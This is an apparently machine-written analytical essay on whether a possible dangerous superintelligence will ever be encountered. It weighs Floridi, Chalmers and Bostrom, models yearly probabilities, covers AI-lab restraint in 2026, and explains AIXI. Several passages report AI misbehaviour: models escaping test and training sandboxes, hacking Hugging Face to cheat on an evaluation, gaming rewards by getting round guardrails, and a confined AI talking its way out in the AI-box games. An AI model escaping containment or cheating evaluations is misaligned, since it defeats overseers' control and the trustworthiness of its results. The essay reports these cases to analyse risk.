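# Whether a dangerous superintelligence that can exist will ever be encountered by humanity

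## What it means for a superintelligence to be possible and to be encountered

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and people have argued ever since about whether one could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Sceptics often reply that such a machine is possible but that no one should expect to encounter it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (spring 2015) that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible".

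By "true AI" he meant a machine with a general mind, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001*, as opposed to a phone assistant. His main reasons were that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering one or understood much about how the brain and human intelligence work. He also distrusted believers' extrapolations from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because many growth curves look exponential at first and then flatten. His example, borrowed from *The Economist*, was that the average weight of a turkey had more than doubled since 1929, and that if the trend continued, turkeys would be far larger than the planet within 6,000 years.

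*Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) separates "will never happen" from "is impossible". Floridi compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the universe will last. Such a calculation involves no contradiction, but nobody will ever see it finished. He is impatient with colleagues who say true AI has just not happened yet. He writes that if murderous machines really were only a matter of time, people ought to panic immediately.

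Floridi is right that the lack of a contradiction in an idea is no reason to expect the thing itself. But his case for "implausible" rests on what engineers knew in 2015 and 2022, and some of that is now out of date. In 2015 he bet that no program would pass a formal Turing test (a judge questions a human and a machine and cannot tell which is which) by July 2018. He won, and in 2022 he still saw no sign of a program that could pass. But in an interview that Public Seminar (2025) published, he said that you can no longer tell the difference between text from chat systems and text written by people.

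Floridi still said that the systems shuffle symbols without understanding them, much as a dishwasher gets dishes clean without washing them the way a person does. He may well be right, but the danger depends on what a system can do. A system that finds a way into a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands what a power grid is. This report therefore defines superintelligence by performance, and an encounter would be no less likely if Floridi were right about understanding.

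### From possible to encountered

We can divide the path to an encounter into four steps. A superintelligence is *possible in principle* if neither logic nor the laws of physics rule it out. It is *feasible* if people could build it with the knowledge, energy, hardware and money they have or can foreseeably get. Once somebody has *built* it, it is *encountered* if it is dangerous and runs where it can affect people.

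*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines "superintelligence is possible" to mean that at least one Turing machine is superintelligent. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and known physics suggests that it can run any program a physical machine can. Fox thinks a superintelligent Turing machine almost surely exists, since it would be odd if the limit for all machines happened to be at the human level. The only things he is confident no machine will ever do are break the laws of physics and compute a function that no Turing machine can compute.

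Membership in that set is cheap, however. There are about 10^301 different programs only a thousand bits long, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, and nobody will find a particular one by trying them in turn. So a person can be certain that the program exists and still doubt that anyone will ever write it down. In terms of probability, with the upright bar standing for "given that":

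P(encountered) = P(possible) × P(feasible | possible) × P(built | feasible) × P(encountered | built)

Suppose a sceptic puts the four factors at 1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.04, or 4%. Someone else puts them at 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 and gets about 77%. I made these numbers up to show the arithmetic. The two people reach very different estimates even though they agree completely about possibility.

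In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of a chain of this kind. The chain has six premises, starting with powerful planning systems becoming "possible and financially feasible" by 2070 and ending with humanity permanently out of power. He multiplied the probabilities of the premises to get about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. Humanity would encounter such a system well before the end of the chain, so his probability of an encounter by 2070 must be at least as high as his final figure.

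Chains of probabilities like this can mislead. The essay *the multiple stage fallacy* describes how the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, for a combined chance of under 2%. After Trump had cleared four, the same method still gave him only 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%. His success so far was evidence that he was good at clearing such hurdles. Likewise, if superintelligence has become feasible, AI research has gone well and investors have seen results, so any estimate of the chance that somebody builds it must assume those conditions. Some philosophers go further and hold that people will build whatever they can build.

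### Training, running and compute

Feasibility depends largely on how much arithmetic a system needs. A modern AI model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a body of examples or score highly on tasks. Running the model uses the numbers to produce answers without changing them. Developers need to train a model only once and can then copy it easily, so a limit on training can prevent a system from existing, while a limit on running mostly restricts how many copies work at once and how fast.

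This report measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Compute is the total number of FLOP needed to train or run an AI system. FLOP per second measures speed, and FLOP per joule measures energy efficiency. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^21 is three orders of magnitude more than 10^18.

Fox cites a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^18 operations per second on about 20 watts. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2023, ran at the same speed. One day at that speed comes to nearly 10^23 FLOP, which would take a machine a thousand times slower almost three years. Frontier's speed did not make it a mind, and Fox argues that software matters as well as hardware, so a cap on compute need not be a cap on intelligence. Researchers therefore also speak of effective compute, which treats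 doubling a method's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the compute.

### Never, not this century, not with present technology

Sceptical arguments often shift between three claims: that superintelligence cannot be built with present technology, that it will not be built this century, and that it will never be built. The first is the easiest to support, because it needs only an estimate of what current methods and machines can do. The second needs a forecast of how fast those will improve. The third is much harder to support, because the yearly chance of somebody building a superintelligence must be zero or shrink quickly towards zero, either because some barrier remains or because people stop trying. If that chance stayed at one in a thousand, the total chance would be about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years.

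Floridi wants to conclude that superintelligence will "never" arrive, or at least "never, to the best of our knowledge". Yet we have no idea how to begin building it only given what we know now, and that can change. A flattening growth curve does imply a limit, but we can't work out how high the limit is from the early part of the curve. Some people point out that experts once wrongly called flight impossible, and Floridi fairly replies that this doesn't make every other supposed impossibility likely. His reply rebuts a bad argument for superintelligence, but it doesn't support "never", which still lacks an argument.

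The computer scientist Toby Walsh defends a narrower claim. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues against runaway growth, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then rises exponentially, but it also predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Walsh therefore agrees with Floridi less than the title suggests.

### The ceiling and the danger threshold

Walsh argues that physics limits every thinking machine and that complex systems may have limits of their own, just as the size of primate social groups seems to be limited. Walsh sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is at or near the limit for intelligence in general or that the limit is far above us.

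The *ceiling* is the highest level of ability that a given limit allows. The *danger threshold* is the level at which a system could do catastrophic harm. **A limit prevents an encounter only if its ceiling lies below the danger threshold.** Suppose that a system starts at the level of a top human expert, and that its first round of improvement adds half of that level, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The system can keep improving forever without reaching twice its starting level. But that ceiling does not protect anyone if the danger threshold is one and a half times the level of a top expert.

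In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond to the objection that nothing in the universe grows without limit. They write that intelligence does not have to grow infinitely to be a threat, because a machine with abilities well above the human level is "dangerous enough". This answers anyone who infers safety merely from the existence of a limit, but the paper does not try to measure how capable a machine must be to be dangerous.

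Carlsmith gives reasons to place it fairly low. The systems that worry him need to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion, so a system could be dangerous well before it counted as a superintelligence. He also thinks human ability is nowhere near a hard limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips tick about ten million times faster, and a skull has room for only so many cells. (Speed alone does not settle it. Walsh's comparison is a dog that thinks faster and still cannot play chess.)

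But Carlsmith also gives reasons to place the threshold higher than people might assume. Beating the best organisations when they have the best tools, including other AI systems, is much harder than beating the best individual. Whether an attempt to seize power succeeds depends on the opposition as well as the system, so the threshold moves as defences improve or decay, and nobody can put a single number on it. Often that does not matter, because a proposed ceiling lies either far above human ability or clearly below it.

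### What counts as an encounter

Humanity encounters a dangerous superintelligence when one runs where it can affect people, even if it is never released to the public and causes no catastrophe. This definition excludes a design on paper and a trained model that is never run, but it includes a dangerous system running inside a company's laboratory, because staff read its answers, act on its advice and run the code it writes.

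Fox, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that a laboratory would have little practical use for a system sealed so well that nobody ever encounters it, because a machine cut off from all information about the real world cannot help with any real problem. Any useful machine has some channel to people, and people are a weak point in its confinement. Fox recounts five role-playing experiments from 2002 in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried, through chat alone, to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded three times. Five games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they count against relying on a guard's resolve.

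More direct evidence now comes from OpenAI, which has acknowledged that models under test got out of their test environment and affected an outside company, according to an IBTimes UK (2026) article on staff warnings about unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson said more generally in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

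The laboratories' unreleased models therefore matter as much as the ones they sell. As of December 2026, the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, with rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. According to an Axios report summarised by Daily Sabah, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of its model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Any proposed upper limit to machine intelligence now has to account for these results. They still fall short of superintelligence as defined above, because nobody has publicly shown a system with that kind of lead across nearly all intellectual work.

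### Machines that others may have built

Humans might also meet a superintelligence that they did not make, though distance and the speed of light limit such encounters. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they hold and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume and that humanity could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, the sky looks empty because these civilisations travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them, which leaves little time to see one before it arrives. If one set out from a billion light years away at nine tenths of light speed, its light would reach us only about 110 million years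 before it did (ignoring the expansion of the universe).

The model applies equally to civilisations run by machines. It depends heavily on the assumption that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread quietly, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is out there. Other papers explain the silence without any expansion. According to *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), civilisations that last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist in our galaxy at the same time and never detect one another. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that technology may have a ceiling not far beyond what we can already imagine building. The fastest human probe has reached 0.00064 of the speed of light, and at that speed it would take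 more than 6,000 years to reach even the nearest star.

So a superintelligence could exist today and remain out of reach for longer than humans have existed. In the remaining cases, humans build the machine on the same planet as the people it could harm.

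## Bostrom and Chalmers: will what can be built be built?

Many people assume that humanity will eventually build whatever it can build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this assumption explicit in his technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". By a possible technology he meant one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

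Bostrom's claim is about the long run, and about capabilities rather than particular devices. Funding decides which capabilities people get first, but he expects them to get the neglected ones too, either by an indirect route or because better instruments eventually make the direct route take very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour decides where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

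A sceptic about superintelligence thinks that some capabilities are permanently out of reach, and Bostrom allows for this. The conjecture would be false, he writes, if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people worked on it. It would also be false if people could develop the only technology that leads to some capability but never did. Floridi's view of true AI is close to the first case, so citing the conjecture against him only restates the disagreement.

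The wording also changed in two later versions, both less defensible than the 2009 one. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a July 2014 talk, Bostrom (2014) said that all "possible general useful technologies" will eventually be developed "unless civilization collapses". The 2009 version made an exception if research merely stopped. A thriving society that decided to leave one technology alone for good would therefore be a counterexample to the 2014 version. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture*, which also lists his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a source, keeps the 2009 condition but drops the words "important basic". The conjecture then covers every capability the laws of physics allow, including the ability to make a teapot the size of the Moon, and nothing in the 2009 text commits Bostrom to that.

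Even that version doesn't imply that humanity will encounter a superintelligence. Bostrom points out that people who obtain a capability may use it in different ways or not at all. His claim would arguably hold in a world where every engineer knew how to build a superintelligence and nobody built one.

### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for superintelligence in particular, and laid the argument out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

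1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", and the argument depends heavily on it.

A system could become dangerous well before it surpasses people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice, so humanity's encounter with one may not depend on step 3.

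For step 2, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent babies. Emulating a brain more accurately is not obviously extendible either. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

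Step 3 rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, and superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase, then reaching it takes log 100 / log 1.1, or about 49, generations. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

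Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. This version is more useful for thinking about danger, because people care about what a system can do in science or war. How closely such abilities rise together is, he says, a substantive open question. If programming skill grew explosively but strategic skill barely improved, the system might stay below the danger threshold in everything except software.

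In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. He also thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Sixteen years later, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs are only one kind of intellectual work, and Mills (2026) writes in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies' internal models have yet to far surpass humans in virtually every field. But how little progress AI had made by 2010 is no longer a reason to doubt step 1.

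### The brain as proof that intelligence can arise physically

About a kilogram and a half of matter in every human skull does human-level intellectual work, so the laws of physics evidently permit matter to do it. Chalmers bases his main argument for step 1 on this. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. He then argues that people will become able to emulate the brain, simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that an emulated brain would be AI.

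Some opponents deny that the brain works like an ordinary computer. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no real understanding, but Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

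The human brain shows that matter can reach human-level intelligence, but not that it can go much further. Chalmers says only that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit the upper limit. This is reasonable, since the birth canal limited the brain's size and foraging limited its energy supply. We can also infer very little from the brain about how long it would take people to build an equivalent, or what it would cost.

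In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates for brain emulation. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure was still missing, and one more for the body and its surroundings. The emulation argument therefore supports expecting superintelligence within centuries, but gives little reason to expect it by 2050. Recent progress has come through machine learning, which he listed in 2010 as another possible route.

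Chalmers's second argument for step 1 is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. The philosopher Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in 10^20, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve, so our own existence is little evidence of how easily it evolves. Chalmers mentions two replies. The first is that a universe where intelligence evolves easily would have many more observers, which on one theory of probability makes it likelier that we are in such a universe. The second is that octopuses seem to have evolved some intelligence independently of us, and this selection effect doesn't undercut that evidence. He concludes that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary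 role.

The weakness does not affect the existence proof, however, because brains are physical objects that think, even if the first one arose by a freak accident.

### "Absent defeaters"

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems. If people lack that capacity, one of his premises is false, but there is no defeater. A critic who heard him speak, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), read the phrase more broadly, as absent "anything that may get in the way". That reading would make the argument trivial, because it would amount to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

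Chalmers therefore counts structural obstacles against his premises. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might not be clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. (If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total would level off at about 21%.) A war that wrecked technology would instead be a situational defeater, and a decision not to build would be a motivational one. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely.

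Chalmers lists scarce resources among the situational defeaters, but he admits in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is not sharp, since one could equally say that people without the energy or the money never had the capacity. If scarcity is a defeater, someone can accept everything Chalmers says and still hold that superintelligence is possible but would take too many resources for humanity ever to encounter it. He thinks it likely that foreseeable energy resources will suffice for many generations of AI+, and that such systems would find ways to get more, but he gives no calculation.

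The 2010 paper drew 26 published commentaries. By Chalmers's count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the milder sceptics, objects in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that Chalmers proves "both too much and too little". Prinz says the reasoning, if it worked, would imply that the singularity has already happened, and in that case we are doomed.

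As Chalmers reconstructs it, the objection uses Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilisations tend to produce superintelligence, and superintelligences run many simulated worlds, then most beings like us live in simulations. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built something that could threaten them. The objector can therefore predict a defeater that will stop humans from ever reaching AI++.

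Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, as a scientist leaves a program running overnight and reads the statistics in the morning. A simulated world that nobody observes is little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to shut it down. Prinz also says that humans might destroy themselves in more ordinary ways, through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers answers that the qualification "absent defeaters" in his argument already allows for this.

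Neither of them can know how superintelligent beings would behave. But in Prinz's scenario, a superintelligence is running our world and might switch it off, so we would already have encountered a dangerous one.

### What a small yearly chance adds up to

To get from "possible" to "will happen", both philosophers need time to do the work. Suppose that superintelligence does not exist yet and that the chance of somebody building one is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on. The chance that somebody has built one by year n is

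P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Everything depends on how the yearly chance changes. Here are five illustrative cases, all starting at 1%:

| How the yearly chance changes | Within 100 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every ten years | practically 100% | 100% |
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every ten years | 14% | 14% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |
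| Halves every year | just under 2% | just under 2% |

If the chance of building a superintelligence is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the total chance can never exceed 2%. Someone could therefore agree that superintelligence is feasible and that the yearly chance never reaches zero, and still bet 49 to 1 against one ever being built.

Bostrom makes the same mathematical point about civilisations that rise and collapse repeatedly. He writes that such a cycle is certain to end eventually unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough. If the chance in year n is 1% divided by n, somebody is certain to build a superintelligence eventually, but it takes about 10^30 years to reach even odds, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

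The yearly chance rises when computing gets cheaper, methods improve, more groups can afford to try, or AI systems take over some of the research. It holds steady if people keep trying at the same rate and learn nothing, which is hard to imagine for long. It falls if research meets a barrier, if a shortage of energy or money makes each attempt harder, or if people decide to stop. In 2026 the factors that raise the chance seem to be stronger, so the table's last row looks like a poor description of the present. That row could become accurate if a barrier appeared or governments enforced a ban.

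The estimated yearly chance should also fall over time because each year without success is evidence that superintelligence may be infeasible. Suppose you think it equally likely that a permanent barrier makes superintelligence infeasible and that there is no barrier and the yearly chance is 2%. The chance that it is built within a century is then about 43%, and the total can never rise above 50% however long you wait. If a hundred years passed without success, you should think a barrier probably exists and put the chance for the next year at only about 0.2%. Without a barrier, continued failure becomes less and less likely as the years pass, so a sceptic who claims that superintelligence will never be built has to identify a barrier.

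### Technologies that people abandoned

People do not always build what they can, as quite a few abandoned technologies show. From 1958 to 1965, American physicists worked on Project Orion, a spaceship that would be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions set off behind a massive plate. They flew a small model with chemical explosives in 1959, and nobody has found a law of physics that forbids the full-sized ship. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended soon after. Concorde was built, and it carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003. It was noisy and expensive and used a lot of fuel, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

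Concorde does not count against the conjecture, because Bostrom claims that people will obtain capabilities, not that they will keep using them, and air forces still fly faster than sound every day. Orion is a better candidate for a counterexample, since nobody has obtained the ability to send thousands of tonnes quickly across the solar system. A defender can answer that some other engine may do it one day. Sixty years is also a short wait compared with the one for the hot-air balloon. People in China apparently flew paper lanterns on hot air before 200 AD, but nobody is known to have gone up in a balloon until 1783.

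These answers are fair, but the conjecture's wording makes them easy to give. It sets no deadline, and "important" and "basic" are vague enough that a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample as too minor or too early to count. Because so little could refute the conjecture, it gives little support to a forecast. Superintelligence, at least, is clearly covered, since the ability to do nearly all intellectual work better than any human is an important basic capability if anything is.

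The abandoned projects are more useful for showing why people stop. Orion had one realistic customer, the US government, which lost interest. Concorde had a cheaper rival that was good enough for most passengers. Superintelligence has several would-be builders, and a cheaper AI that did most of the same work would be a step towards it, but the builders could still run out of money.

Cases of deliberate restraint are closer to what stopping AI would require. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by early 2018, but there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human baby. Many countries forbid it, and few people badly want it. Restraint has worked less well when someone wanted what was forbidden. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the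 birth of gene-edited twins, despite broad agreement in his field against such work.

### Restraint in 2026

If people could build a dangerous superintelligence and chose not to, the simplest reading is that Bostrom's condition has failed for that technology, because the effort to develop it has ceased. He gives no reason to expect a capability that nobody is working towards. On a strict reading, his condition is about science as a whole, so a permanent halt to one field while the others continued would make the conjecture itself false. Such a halt would get harder to maintain, though. By Bostrom's reasoning, progress in other fields brings better instruments and understanding, which keep reducing the effort that a neglected technology needs, so a ban has to stop smaller and smaller projects as the decades pass. The one kind of long-lasting standstill that Bostrom describes in any detail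 has a serious drawback, because it depends on a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance.

Chalmers's prediction about motivational defeaters looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

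OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused briefly. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. If the yearly chance of a superintelligence is a constant 1%, a single six-week delay lowers the chance over the century by less than 0.05 percentage points, so the delay's value lies in whatever safety work people do in the meantime.

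On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed a longer-lasting arrangement, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, as Constantin reports. But the post that contains the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under the proposal, a company that showed adequate safeguards each time could eventually cross every limit.

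They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their scores and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

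A company held back by a limit on perplexity could rely more on methods whose gains the score misses, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mills's sources worry about this method, among others, because more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, including by getting round safety guardrails. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards a more dangerous way of making the same progress.

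A limit also has to bind everyone. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of building a superintelligence, together they have a chance of about 4.9% per year. If four of them stop for good, the chance drops to 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might prevent the creation of AI for safety's sake. The consensus was that it would not, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Altman and Brockman have the same worry about rival companies, so they want shared rules.

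Some insiders favour a milder form of restraint, in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access only through particular products, such as tools for science or mathematics. Keeping a dangerous system out of criminals' hands would be a major benefit, but it would not prevent an encounter, because the company would still use the model and the products would carry its work to the outside world. According to IBTimes UK, the two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The agent whose escape led to OpenAI's September pause was still in training, before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

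## AIXI: an ideal agent that no computer can run

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the clearest example of a superintelligence that nobody will ever encounter. Hutter specified it completely in one line of mathematics, but no computer can run it.

AIXI learns by reinforcement. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. An AIXI that plays chess might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI starts with no information about its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed lifetime.

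### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats its surroundings as a computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. It does not know which program, so it considers all of them. It rules out every program whose output would have differed from what it has seen, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, proposed this kind of weighting in 1964. It is an exact form of Ockham's razor, in which simple explanations count for more but complicated ones are kept as long as they fit.

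Suppose that only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, which makes its probability 8/9. If the shorter program is right, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the longer one is right, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives 20. The left button's expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.9, and the right button's is 1/9 × 20, or about 2.2, so AIXI presses the right one. If it gets no reward, it rules out the longer program and presses the left button from then on.

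Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for the action a in cycle k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here o and r are observations and rewards, m is the last cycle of the agent's life, and U is a universal computer that runs q on the agent's actions.

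The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular history. The square brackets contain the total reward in that history from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima work through the future one cycle at a time, averaging over what the surroundings might do and assuming AIXI takes the best action at every later step. "Arg max" then picks the present action with the highest expected total reward.

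Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also defined a score for general intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, and AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which both men helped write, therefore places AIXI at the top of a scale, above any superintelligence that people could build.

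Even AIXI can fail. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes a world where the first action leads either to heaven, with full reward forever, or to hell, with none. No agent can know beforehand which action is which, so none can be sure of doing well. A bad choice of starting weights can also do lasting damage. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes weights that make AIXI almost certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI may then stick to the routine and never learn that this belief is false.

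### Why it is uncomputable

AIXI must determine what a program would print to check whether it fits AIXI's history, but some programs run forever without printing anything more. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can distinguish programs that will never finish from those that just need longer. There are also infinitely many programs to check. A real computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimates would approach the right values, but there would be no way to calculate how far off they still were. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable" for this reason.

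If no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine can, as known physics indicates, then AIXI is impossible even in principle. We can infer little from this about other superintelligences. Walsh argued that no improvement in performance makes undecidable problems decidable. Humans can't solve those problems either. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees with Walsh but replies that a system doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

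### AIXItl and the 50-byte problem

To get something computable, Hutter designed AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward for it. AIXItl works like this:

1. Before it starts, it writes out every string of a certain length and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never claims too much reward.
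2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and drops any longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history so far and cuts off any that takes more than t steps.
4. It performs the action of the program with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent a bad program from being chosen because of an inflated claim. Hutter showed that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, as measured by these claims, as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof. So if one of those programs can outperform humans, AIXItl can too. AIXItl excludes programs without a short enough proof, even if they act brilliantly.

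This requires an impractical amount of computation. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^l programs of l bits. Running each of them for up to t steps takes on the order of t × 2^l steps in every cycle. Checking the proofs beforehand takes far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

When l is 400 bits, or 50 bytes, 2^l is about 2.6 × 10^120. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 elementary operations. He started from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is a constant of about 10^−34 joule-seconds. He then applied this limit to the energy of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang, and multiplied the result by the age of the universe. *Natural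 Intelligence* (2025) still uses this figure.

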